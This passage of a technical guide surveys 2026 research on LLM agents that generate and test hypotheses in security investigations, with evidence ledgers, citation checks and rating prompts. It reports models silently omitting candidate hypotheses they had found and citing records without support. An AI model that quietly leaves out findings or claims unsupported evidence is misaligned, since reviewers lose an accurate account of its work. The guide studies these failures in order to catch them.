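*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether structured techniques help models generate hypotheses. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from six fields. The 146 IT cases come from post-mortems, reports that engineers publish after an outage or other failure. The rest cover biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance and accident investigation.

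For each case, a model rewrote a finished report or paper as a file of facts without the conclusion. A second agent checked that the file did not reveal the answer and that it contained enough evidence to support a hypothesis. The 15 tested models then proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence. A typical IT case might include sudden server errors and fragments of logs, and a model could propose that the cause was a memory leak or two services blocking each other.

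Each model worked in two modes. In one it answered in a single pass, and in the other it could choose and combine techniques from a library of 12, including ACH, an assumptions check, brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the premortem. The library's ACH keeps Heuer's ranking rule. In its brainstorming technique, the model takes technical, organisational and contrarian viewpoints before narrowing the list.

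Another model, seed-2.0-pro, compared the sets of hypotheses two at a time. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the first set. The researchers converted the outcomes into chess-style ratings that start at 1,500. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Rating without techniques | Change with techniques, all fields | Change with techniques, IT cases |
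|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2.5 | 1,308 | +88 | +32 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 1,578 | +9 | +51 |
| gpt-5.4 | 1,623 | +6 | +21 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1,645 | +7 | −10 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 1,537 | −44 | −27 |
| claude-opus-4.6 | 1,643 | −58 | −17 |

Across all fields, nine models improved with the techniques and six got worse, and the change was almost unrelated to how well a model did without them (a rank correlation of −0.10). On the IT cases, ten of the 15 improved. A builder therefore has to test whether the techniques help a particular model on a particular kind of case. Each model chose its own combination of techniques, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of ACH.

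Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' intermediate analysis and found a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model identifies several plausible explanations but submits only a few of them. They describe this as one possible cause of the losses and do not count how often it happened. It is unlikely to explain most of claude-opus-4.6's loss, because that loss came mainly from the three scientific fields, where the task called for a single hypothesis.

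Compression can produce the missing column in the phishing case. The model may include an approved test in its notes but leave it off the list that goes into the matrix. A builder can make such omissions visible by saving every candidate with an identifier and having code reject the final list unless each absent candidate has a recorded reason, such as a merger with another hypothesis or specific evidence that disproves it.

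HypoArena's ratings measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, not whether it leads to a correct verdict. The benchmark includes a reference set for each case, which a model wrote from the finished report. On the IT cases, three models' single-pass answers outranked the reference sets, even though the reports contained the investigators' findings. The judge was also told to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones. That is reasonable for most purposes, but it could penalise a set that retains deception as a hypothesis without direct evidence for it. Human experts ranked the models overall in nearly the same order as the judge, but they did not assess any IT cases.

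### Hypotheses that direct an investigation

In HypoArena the facts are fixed, whereas in a live investigation each hypothesis can determine where to search next. Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, built a system that works this way. A conventional anomaly detector first scans records of which programs touched which files and network connections, and flags programs that behave unlike others of the same name. Language-model agents then take over:

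1. The Analyst compares each flagged item with normal behaviour and decides whether it is an indicator of compromise, meaning a trace of the attack.
2. The Investigator examines what each confirmed indicator did and passes suspicious neighbouring items back to the Analyst.
3. The Leader arranges the confirmed indicators into a kill chain, the usual sequence of stages in an attack, and proposes hypotheses about whatever doesn't fit.

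The Leader can hypothesize that a stage of the attack is missing from the sequence, or that an indicator with no place in the sequence is a false positive. In the first case, if the intruder moved from one machine to another but no stolen credentials have been found, the Leader may propose that credentials were stolen and send the other agents to look for evidence of the theft. Each hypothesis must refer to indicators already on record and be falsifiable, and the Leader's prompt requires it to name specific log items when it requests further investigation. The loop stops when the attack sequence is coherent and has no gaps left to pursue, or when the Leader runs out of testable hypotheses.

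Yan and colleagues tested the system on five days of simulated attacks from a US defence research exercise, which left 49 known indicators. The anomaly detector found 14 of them. The agents' investigation raised the total to 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2, an average increase of 161%. An earlier system, OCR-APT, which mostly filters its initial alerts, ended with 62% fewer indicators than it started with.

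The experiment does not show how much the Leader's hypotheses contributed, because the Investigator already expands the search before the Leader begins and no test removed the Leader alone. When the researchers removed the Analyst's access to examples of normal behaviour, the Analyst kept confirming harmless oddities as attacks, and the search grew until it exhausted the computing resources, before the Leader could correct it.

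ProvAgent's hypotheses also fall short as rival explanations because they concern parts of one attack story. The system assumes that all of a day's alerts belong to the same campaign, so it could combine two unrelated intrusions into a single false narrative. Searching for missing stages also encourages the agents to look for evidence that confirms the story.

Under the second stopping rule, if the Leader runs out of hypotheses before the sequence makes sense, it treats the remaining suspected attack activity as false positives. It could also dismiss a real attack this way if an intruder has deleted the logs of the missing stage. Yan and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that nobody can tamper with the audit logs. The agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instead records an empty search as an unresolved gap unless the result supports a benign explanation.

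## Gathering and recording the evidence

For each hypothesis on the list, an agent needs to run a search whose results could count for or against it, and record those results so that later steps can check them. It may instead run only the searches likely to favour its leading hypothesis, or write conclusions that nothing in its records supports.

### Searches that can refute a hypothesis

In the invented case of the stolen files, suppose the agent's leading hypothesis is that an outsider used the employee's password. It could run either of these searches on the login records:

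```
1.  user = "mkeller" AND country != "US"
2.  session = "8841", show device_id
```

The first search lists every foreign login on the account. Additional foreign logins would seem to confirm that an outsider used the account, but finding only the known one wouldn't count against that hypothesis, because an outsider may have needed only one. The second search shows which computer opened the suspicious session. An unknown computer would fit the hypothesis, while the employee's company laptop would count against it unless the outsider controlled the laptop too.

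Before any search, an agent can write down which result would make its hypothesis less likely. If it can't name one, it should probably search for something else. An empty result is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the log would have recorded it. The wording of a query also matters, because an agent that searches for a suspected group's name will mostly find reports about that group and may never see that another group uses the same malware.

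People tend to look for evidence that fits their guess. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule they followed by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, but it would show that the guess was wrong, because the rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and those six had tried far more triples that contradicted their guesses than the others had.

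In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this game. In each of 80 games, the opening triple fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. The model had 45 turns. On each turn it stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple followed the hidden rule. The researchers called a test compatible if the triple fitted the model's guess and incompatible if it did not.

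The experiment covered eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 11 configurations. All 11 ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Success ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations with a higher ratio generally found the rule more often. But the ratio doesn't fully explain success, because turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

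Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model has to take one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, it has to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement, and each triple is labeled "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so that neither answer suggests failure. The table gives the average success rates.

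| Configurations | Original prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both prompts helped when models reasoned before answering, but Dual-Goal hurt on average when they didn't. The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the models' own Think-in-Opposites games, and afterwards the models did about as well without the prompt as they had with it. The habit partly carried over to a different puzzle, in which the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine, but prompting for opposites worked better there.

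A compatible test can refute a hypothesis if the true rule is narrower than the guess, so an incompatible test is not always better. Suppose an investigator thinks that every computer with an old remote-access program was infected, when only the unpatched ones were. Checking another computer with the program is a compatible test, and finding a clean one refutes the hypothesis. In log searches, it is therefore more useful to ask whether any possible result would be evidence against the hypothesis than to count incompatible tests.

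### How a suggestion changes an agent's search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave newer models a search tool and a task that, unlike a number game, involved finding documents. For this experiment they built 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In each world, three firsthand records from the time supported the right author, three later documents supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant. The agent had eight actions, each of which could be either a keyword search that returned up to three results or opening a document in full.

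In one condition the agent received only the question. In another, the user added a belief in the wrong author and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu compared the two conditions on three measures:

- **Accuracy drop:** how much less often the agent gave the right answer after the wrong suggestion.
- **Surfacing drop:** how much less often its search results included at least one document supporting the right author.
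- **Opening drop:** how much less often it opened at least one of those documents.

The first three columns of figures are in percentage points. The last column shows how often the agent's queries contained the wrong author's name, first without the suggestion and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy drop | Surfacing drop | Opening drop | Queries with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 14% → 79% |
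| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 15% → 68% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 0% → 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12% → 8% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 10% → 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 16% → 29% |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost accuracy at the search stage. They included the suggested name in most of their queries, and the keyword search returned documents containing that name, so evidence for the other author rarely appeared. When they did open such evidence, they seldom followed the suggestion. Sol followed it in none of 66 runs, and Luna in 12% of 41. Accuracy hardly changed for the two Sonnets and Opus 5, which left the name out of most of their queries, found the contrary evidence about as often as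 before, and almost never followed the suggestion after reading it.

Other models failed at a later step. Qwen3-Next usually had the contrary documents in its results but often did not open them. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened them nearly as often as before but still gave the wrong author in 18%, 25% and 45% of those runs, respectively.

The study can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from a habit of copying the user's words, because both produce the same queries in a keyword search. The effect also isn't necessarily bias in the usual sense, since the agent may simply have trusted the user. Correct suggestions generally improved accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points. When the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by less than ten points in either direction. In a SOC, a hypothesis that a colleague has already written in the ticket, such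 as "probably the vulnerability scanner again", may therefore be riskier than one the agent forms itself.

Xiao and Yu also tested two added instructions on six models. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. After a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. It made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.6, which had little room to improve. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. The second instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. It helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate can comply without looking for another.

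In another experiment in the study, the researchers swapped the order of two documents on the first page of search results. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nearly every model, by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine where the effect was clear. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, its order made almost no difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the models no longer had to search in the second task, but it suggests that it's better to collect the evidence first and then judge it together.

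The other experiment filled the agent's history with ten steps on a dead end. Without any history, Qwen3-Next always reached a productive search. It did so 87% of the time after ten irrelevant steps, but only 23.5% of the time after ten dead-end steps. The effect on most other models was much smaller, between 4 and 17 points. An agent that takes over a stalled investigation may do better with the evidence alone than with the full history of failed searches, although it then needs some other way to avoid repeating them.

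Ordinary code can enforce part of this. It can require at least one search for each hypothesis, including the benign ones, and at least one that names only the machine, account or file under investigation. With these rules, the GPT-5.6 models would have retrieved the right author's documents more often, though the rules would have made little difference to MiniMax M2.5, which already had those documents.

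### What the ledger records

Search results should go into an evidence ledger, a stored record of evidence items with their sources, which later steps cite but do not rewrite. The small schema for the hypothesis matrix had only three fields for each item. A working ledger needs at least these:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that points to exactly one stored record | Lets a rating cite the item |
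| Quotation | The exact words of the log line or document | Keeps the record apart from anyone's reading of it |
| Source | The file and line, or the page and its retrieval date | Lets a reviewer see the surrounding text |
| Time | When the event happened, and when someone collected the record | Puts events in order and exposes late additions |
| Reliability | What produced the record, its past accuracy, and whether an intruder could have altered it | Helps decide how much weight it deserves |
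| Dependence | The identifiers of any items it derives from | Stops one observation from counting twice |

In the case of the stolen files, two entries might look like this:

```
{ id: "E4",
  quotation: "10:12:08 login ok user=mkeller src=203.0.113.7",
  source: "vpn-gateway.log, line 48211",
  event_time: "2026-03-02 10:12:08 UTC",
  collected: "2026-03-03 09:40 UTC",
  reliability: "gateway shows no sign of tampering",
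  depends_on: [] }

{ id: "E5",
  quotation: "Impossible travel alert: mkeller",
  source: "alert 7730",
  event_time: "2026-03-02 10:12:41 UTC",
  collected: "2026-03-03 09:41 UTC",
  reliability: "automatic rule, many false alarms",
  depends_on: ["E4"] }
```

The alert in E5 exists only because the login in E4 triggered a rule. Without the last field, this one observation would appear in the matrix as two rows of evidence about the employee's guilt or innocence.

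A label for a record is useful only if the link between the two is preserved. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied saved runs of an agent working in a simulated bank. The agent had to cite its inputs with labels such as "in-3" before each action. Two other models, acting as forensic examiners, then had to identify the earlier record each citation referred to. In one version, the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records. The answer depended on that table in 28 of the 64 cases, so the correct response in those cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

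Anthropic's Sonnet named a record anyway in 26 of the 28 cases. Its guess was right 22 times, and a grader who checked only the answers would have marked those correct. In one case, a bill contained the account number that the agent later paid. "In-3" was that bill, as one would naturally assume, but nothing in the examiner's file established the link. Supplying the table led both models to give more answers that the file supported, but replacing the labels with random ones did not reliably help.

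The ledger also has to stay unchanged while later steps use it. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of software-engineering agents, uses an append-only log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. Each new record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

hash = SHA-256(previous hash + record)

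Altering an old record breaks every hash that follows, and a program can find the break by recomputing the chain. Someone with full control of the ledger could recompute all the hashes, so investigators should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The chain can reveal only changes made after a record was entered, so if a model misquotes a log line, the misquote still gets a valid hash. *Soei* stores fingerprints of files in its log instead of their contents, so an investigator has to preserve the originals separately.

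*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a forensic workflow in which every item keeps the same identifier from extraction to the final graph. A program can therefore compare the model's version of an item with the original and find whatever the model changed.

### Exact quotations

*Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around verbatim quotation. The agent investigates distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until it stops responding. Lightweight monitoring runs continuously, and only an anomaly triggers an investigation. Ordinary code then turns a sample of the captured packets into an "Evidence Pack", a compact text with statistics and readable fragments of the traffic. The language model, OpenPangu-7B, receives only this pack.

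Chen and colleagues' Quote Rule requires each item of key evidence in the model's answer to contain at least one exact string from the pack. The model must give two to six such items, along with the type of attack, a short explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It may not identify a protocol from port numbers, because attackers can randomise them, and it should prefer "unknown" if the traffic's structure is unclear.

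The Quote Rule is part of the prompt. The validation code checks that the answer is well-formed and has the right fields, and returns any errors to the model for correction. Chen and colleagues do not describe the code checking the quotations against the pack. A few lines of code could search the stored text for each quoted string and reject the answer if any is missing.

Holmes correctly identified the type of attack in six of ten incidents listed as representative from a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks. Two of the four errors were answers that were too general, such as "other reflection" for an attack that bounced traffic off Microsoft database servers. The other two were plainly wrong. In one, the evidence pack showed that 97.7% of packets carried only the ACK flag, which acknowledges received data, but Holmes called it a SYN flood, an attack that uses requests to open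 new connections, with 95% confidence. Average confidence was slightly higher for the four errors (92%) than for the six correct answers (87%).

With the pack beside the verdict, a network engineer can find the mistake in seconds, which a bare label wouldn't allow. Ten incidents with one small model are weak evidence of how often a stronger one would err. A quotation check wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the numbers in the pack were right and the model misread them. Exact quotations can also mislead by omission. The login line in E4 would mean something different if the next line showed that the session ended because the user failed a second identity check. The source field includes a line number so that readers can check the surrounding lines.

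### Reliability, repetition and time

The reliability and dependence fields affect the analysis only if the model takes them into account. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagreed. In the basic comparison, one source's earlier reports had been correct 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The researchers then swapped only these track records and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better one. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had been more reliable.

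The test of dependence had three steps: repeating a report, having a second speaker pass on the same original record, and giving the second speaker a separate record. Only the last step adds new evidence. The table gives the size of each change in percentage points, regardless of direction, for six of the models.

| Model | Named the more reliable source | Histories exchanged | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Separate record |
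|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 23.0 | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.0 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but GPT-6 Sol based every choice on this knowledge, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. The models were better at telling independent evidence from repetition. A separate record affected each model's choices more than a repeated report or an extra speaker did, and the difference was very large for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol still changed many of their choices when a report was simply repeated. The effect of independence also depended on how the evidence was arranged. In another part of the benchmark, it shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by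 less than a point.

These scenarios have no correct answer, so a bigger effect isn't necessarily better. A record of 7 out of 8 is a reason to prefer a source, though not to follow it every time. But a model that ignores a source's history altogether will treat a log from a compromised machine like one from an intact machine, even if the ledger records the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then changed how they presented the facts to three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised the effect of source history from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger barely increased the effect further, though it made these two models about ten points more sensitive to whether reports came from separate records. Adding a rule on how to weigh evidence to the ledger raised the effects of source history to 64.4 and 65.0 points,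 respectively. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout. These results come from a single model family, but they suggest that a builder who adds a reliability field should also tell the model how to use it.

Code can do more than a prompt to check whether items of evidence depend on each other. It can follow the links in each item back to the originals and count them. If three security companies blame the same group and two of them cite the third, the ledger has three entries but one original. Code can't find a link that nobody recorded, and reports on an intrusion often don't say where a detail came from. Neither field can show that an attacker didn't plant the item, so that remains an assumption.

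The order of ledger entries can also affect a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues independently varied the times of events and the order in which the text mentioned them. Changing the event times shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52 points, and changing the text order shifted them by 44. For GPT-6 Sol, the shifts were 100 and 0 points. A builder who doesn't know whether a model is sensitive to text order can shuffle the ledger, rerun the analysis and see whether the answer changes.

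### A team of agents with separate roles

Another way to keep an analysis tied to its evidence is to divide the work among agents with separate roles. In a post of 3 June 2026 on the Predictive Defense Blog, Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, described a weekend project to build an intelligence team out of AI agents. The team had six roles:

1. A stakeholder interviewer talks to the customer, finds out which decision the intelligence is for, and turns the conversation into one main question with several sub-questions.
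2. A collection planner works out what data each sub-question needs and chooses from a database of trusted sources, each with a trust score. It has to use a variety of sources.
3. An intelligence collector retrieves the material word for word, without summarising or interpreting it. If the planned sources have nothing, it may search the open internet but must mark those results as unverified.
4. An analysis coordinator picks the techniques that suit the question.
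5. Analyst agents, one for each technique, carry out the analysis.
6. A reporter writes the result for its intended reader, with a main judgement that takes under 30 seconds to read, followed by the alternatives.

The analysts worked in a loop that started with a broad list of scenarios from a creative technique. The loop also included trying to refute scenarios, weighing the evidence and checking assumptions. The agents could talk to one another and send the team back to collect more evidence when they found a gap.

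In principle, this design addresses most of the problems described above. It stores exact words and carries trust scores through to the final analysis. It also tries to prevent a biased search by having the planner give the collector instructions on what to look for and where, but not the question, so that the collector cannot favour a particular answer.

Such blinding is hard to achieve, because a list of things to find can reveal the question. A collector that receives a request for one group's past targets, malware and servers can infer whom the team suspects. A planner can hide this by requesting the same material on several groups, though this makes the search longer.

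Dimyanoglu judged that the project didn't work, and the post's title is a question followed by the answer "Apparently Not". One weekend project is weak evidence of what a more developed system could do.

Word-for-word collection keeps the source material intact, but later agents in any such team can still draw on their training data. A reporting agent could therefore name a group that none of the sources mentions, and a reader would notice only by comparing the report with the collected material.

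### Instructions and checks

An instruction such as "Use only the evidence provided" makes unsupported claims less likely, by an amount that varies with the model and the prompt. A check is code that runs after the model has answered and rejects unsupported claims, so it does not rely on the model following instructions. Holmes's Quote Rule and the sourcing rule in *Structured Analysis Skill* are both instructions.

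With a ledger in place, code can easily confirm that every identifier in the report exists, that every quotation matches the stored text, and that every group, address and file name in the report appears in at least one of the items it cites. The third check would catch a group that the model had added from its training data. It needs a list of aliases, because security companies give the same group different names. A flagged name isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may have added a true detail that the collector missed. In that case the right response is to find a source for it, as with the correct guesses in the study by Yun and colleagues.

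Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DiagChain*, built a check of this kind into an agent that reconstructs attacks from logs. Its evidence comes as cards, each with an identifier, source, type, content and, where available, a time. The agent drafts the attack as a series of steps and cites cards for each. The code keeps a list of the cards that the agent has actually retrieved, and uses it twice:

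1. When the agent submits its answer, the code looks for steps that cite no retrieved card. If it finds any and the agent has turns left, it turns the submission into a new search for the claims, names and times in those steps.
2. At the end, it deletes every citation to a card that the agent never retrieved, and then deletes every step with no citations left.

Every step in a finished reconstruction has a real, retrieved record attached. The first use is more helpful because it lets the agent look for the missing support before the code removes the step. A builder might also keep the deleted steps in a separate list, since some could be good leads.

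Liu and colleagues tested six configurations on 69 attack scenarios with 849 steps in all. Even with these checks, the best configuration got only 39.6% of the steps right at every stage, from finding the evidence to putting it in order. The smaller models often retrieved the right records but left them out of their answers, while the larger ones more often got the order wrong. The code can guarantee that a cited record exists and that the agent has seen it, but an agent that cites a genuine but irrelevant login still passes. To catch that error, a person or another model has to read the record and judge whether it supports the claim.

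## Rating each item of evidence against each hypothesis

Once the evidence is in the ledger, the model can fill in the matrix. Each cell needs only a small judgement, but a builder can easily ask for the wrong one.

### What a rating means

A cell rating describes how expected an item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is what analysts estimate in Heuer's numerical version of ACH. It does not describe how likely the hypothesis is. For example, if the company's vulnerability scanner is running, a burst of connection attempts is almost certain. An intruder would cause one too, so the burst alone doesn't make it almost certain that the scanner is running.

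If a model rates how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, instead of how likely the evidence is given the hypothesis, its ratings will favour whichever hypothesis it already rated most likely. In the case of the stolen files, suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to an outsider having used the employee's password. New evidence then shows that the copying followed a folder structure that few people outside the employee's team knew. Say the chance of seeing this is 0.1 if an outsider did it and 0.6 if the employee did. The evidence would be surprising under the outsider hypothesis, so that cell should be marked I (inconsistent). But the odds in favour of the outsider only fall from 9:1 to 9:6, which leaves that hypothesis 60% likely, so a model that rates the cell by whether the outsider is still the best explanation will mark it C (consistent).

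A second independent item of the same strength should bring the odds to 9:36, or 20%. If the model rates each item separately, starting from its original 90% every time, it gives the second and third items a C as well. The outsider hypothesis then gets a column of C's, although every item in it points towards the employee.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separates the two quantities in a benchmark on which models forecast whether a scientific hypothesis is true as evidence arrives item by item. It measures the weight of each item as a change in log-odds, where *p* is the probability of the hypothesis:

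weight = log(*p* after / (1 − *p* after)) − log(*p* before / (1 − *p* before))

In the invented case, each item has a weight of about −1.8 for the outsider hypothesis, even though the first lowers that hypothesis's probability by 30 percentage points and the second by 40. A builder can spot-check a rating by asking the model for the probability of the hypothesis with and without the item. A C rating next to a strongly negative weight suggests that the model rated the hypothesis instead of the evidence. The weight can't replace the rating, because with three or more hypotheses it also depends on the probability the model assigns to each rival.

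The word "consistent" causes a different problem, because most evidence is logically compatible with most hypotheses. The foreign login, for instance, doesn't contradict the insider hypothesis, since it may have come through a server abroad, but it is still surprising if that hypothesis is true. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) includes a rating prompt that tells the model to give two unrelated claims 10 out of 10 for consistency. That is logically correct, but in a hypothesis matrix unrelated evidence should get an N. A model may also treat weak evidence as support without any such instruction. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that coincidental evidence could affect a model's confidence in much the same way as good evidence, on two of the measures it used.

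One published comparison comes close to testing a model's cell ratings against a person's. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter. The philosopher Paul Thagard later rated by hand how well statements from the Navy's investigation fitted with one another and with hypotheses about the aircraft. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) had GPT-4 rate the same pairs ten times each. Where GPT-4's median rating differed most from Thagard's, the paper describes the model's as more reasonable.

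This is weak support for model ratings, because the people who ran the comparison also decided which rating was better. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), which reports the same comparison, notes that Thagard had recognised some of the disputed pairs as consistent but marked them inconsistent for technical reasons. At least one disputed pair consisted of two hypotheses, whereas a cell in a matrix pairs a hypothesis with an item of evidence.

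### A prompt for one cell

The following prompt is illustrative. It asks for one rating and leaves out the other hypotheses.

```
You will read an observation and a possible explanation.
Suppose that the explanation is true. Do not judge whether it is.

The rater should first describe what the records would probably show if the hypothesis were true, then compare the evidence with that description. If the two fit only with a further assumption, the rater should state the assumption but not rely on it when choosing the rating.

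C = an observation of this kind would be expected
I = an observation of this kind would be surprising
N = the explanation gives no reason to expect it or be surprised

If you do not know enough to judge, set can_judge to false
and leave the rating empty.

Observation E2: Someone logged in to the employee's account from
a foreign address while the employee's badge was in use at the office.

Explanation H1: The employee copied the files.
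```

A good answer would look like this:

```
{ evidence_id: "E2",
  hypothesis_id: "H1",
  expected_if_true: "Logins from the office or the employee's home.",
  comparison: "The login came from abroad, but the badge places
               the employee in the office.",
  assumption_needed: "The employee used a server abroad to hide.",
  can_judge: true,
  rating: "I" }
```

The phrase "of this kind" matters because any exact record, with its address and time to the second, is extremely improbable under every hypothesis. A model that judged the exact record could rate every item as inconsistent (I). The assumption field records what might explain away a conflict without letting it change the rating, and a later key assumptions check can collect these entries. The can_judge field shows whether the model knows enough to rate the evidence. Without it, a model that doesn't know a log format may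 choose neutral (N), which would wrongly record that the evidence has no bearing on the hypothesis.

The builder should also leave out the alert's title, its severity, the case summary and any earlier verdict, because they all hint at an answer. The title "Impossible travel alert", for instance, already suggests that someone else was using the account.

The prompt already contains the observation when the model writes what it would expect under a hypothesis, so the model may adjust its prediction to fit. A stricter design uses a separate call for each hypothesis to generate and store predictions before the model is given any evidence. Five hypotheses require only five extra calls, but general predictions will not cover every item of evidence.

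### One call, twenty calls or a hundred

For a matrix with 20 items and 5 hypotheses, a builder can ask the model for all 100 ratings at once, one row at a time, or one cell at a time.

| Procedure | Calls | What the model sees in each call | What the procedure loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | All the evidence, all the hypotheses and its own earlier ratings | Independence between ratings |
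| One row per call | 20 | One item and all five hypotheses | Connections between items |
| One cell per call | 100 | One item and one hypothesis | Connections between items, and direct comparison of the hypotheses |

In a single call, the model has written 25 ratings by the time it reaches the sixth row. Those ratings show which hypothesis is ahead and may influence the remaining 75. However, a single call also lets the model connect related items. For example, a foreign login and a badge swipe at the office are each unremarkable, but together they count against the employee. The other two procedures miss such connections unless someone first combines the items into one row, as E2 does.

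Rating one row of the matrix per call, with one item of evidence against all five hypotheses, follows Heuer's instructions most closely. The model has to compare how surprising the item would be under each hypothesis, and it applies the same standard to all five. The call leaves out the ratings from other rows but includes every hypothesis, so a model biased towards one hypothesis can still skew the row in its favour.

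Rating one cell per call prevents the model from trading one hypothesis off against another. But the model's standard can shift between calls, so a borderline item may get a C under one hypothesis and an N under another only because the model's output varies. Hiding the rival hypotheses is also only partly effective, because a model that reads "The employee copied the files" can easily guess that the alternative is an outsider.

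A builder could also make five calls, one for each column. That would cost less than making 20, but the model would then evaluate one hypothesis at a time, which ACH is supposed to prevent.

### What happens when models grade text

The most closely related measurements come from models that grade text against several criteria, such as grammar, structure and argument. Anyone building such a grader must also choose between one large call and many small ones.

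Human examiners are prone to a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay pulls all its marks in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for this effect in 12 models that marked 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. It measured the halo as the correlation that remained between the five marks after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality, marker severity and criterion difficulty. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a reduction.

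Sunkavalli added the test of separate calls after the planned analyses, so it is exploratory. The audit also does not establish whether models show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they showed at least as much as trained examiners, but a better-matched comparison suggested that they showed less.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, make 5,003 judgements in two ways, with a separate call for each criterion and with a single call covering all the criteria for a text. The two procedures were equally accurate to within five points in 16 of the 27 pairings of a model with a data set. Another 7 pairings were inconclusive, and 4 showed a clear difference, two in favour of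 each procedure.

The two procedures were similarly accurate overall but often led to different individual judgements. Luna's answer differed between them 24% of the time, DeepSeek's 23% and Gemini's 12%. Part of this is ordinary variation, since repeating identical calls on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 12% and 7% of the answers, respectively. On that sample, changing the procedure altered more answers than repeating the call did, by between 3.5 and 10 percentage points. These differences matter more for a matrix than for an average grade, because one or two cells can decide which hypothesis ranks first.

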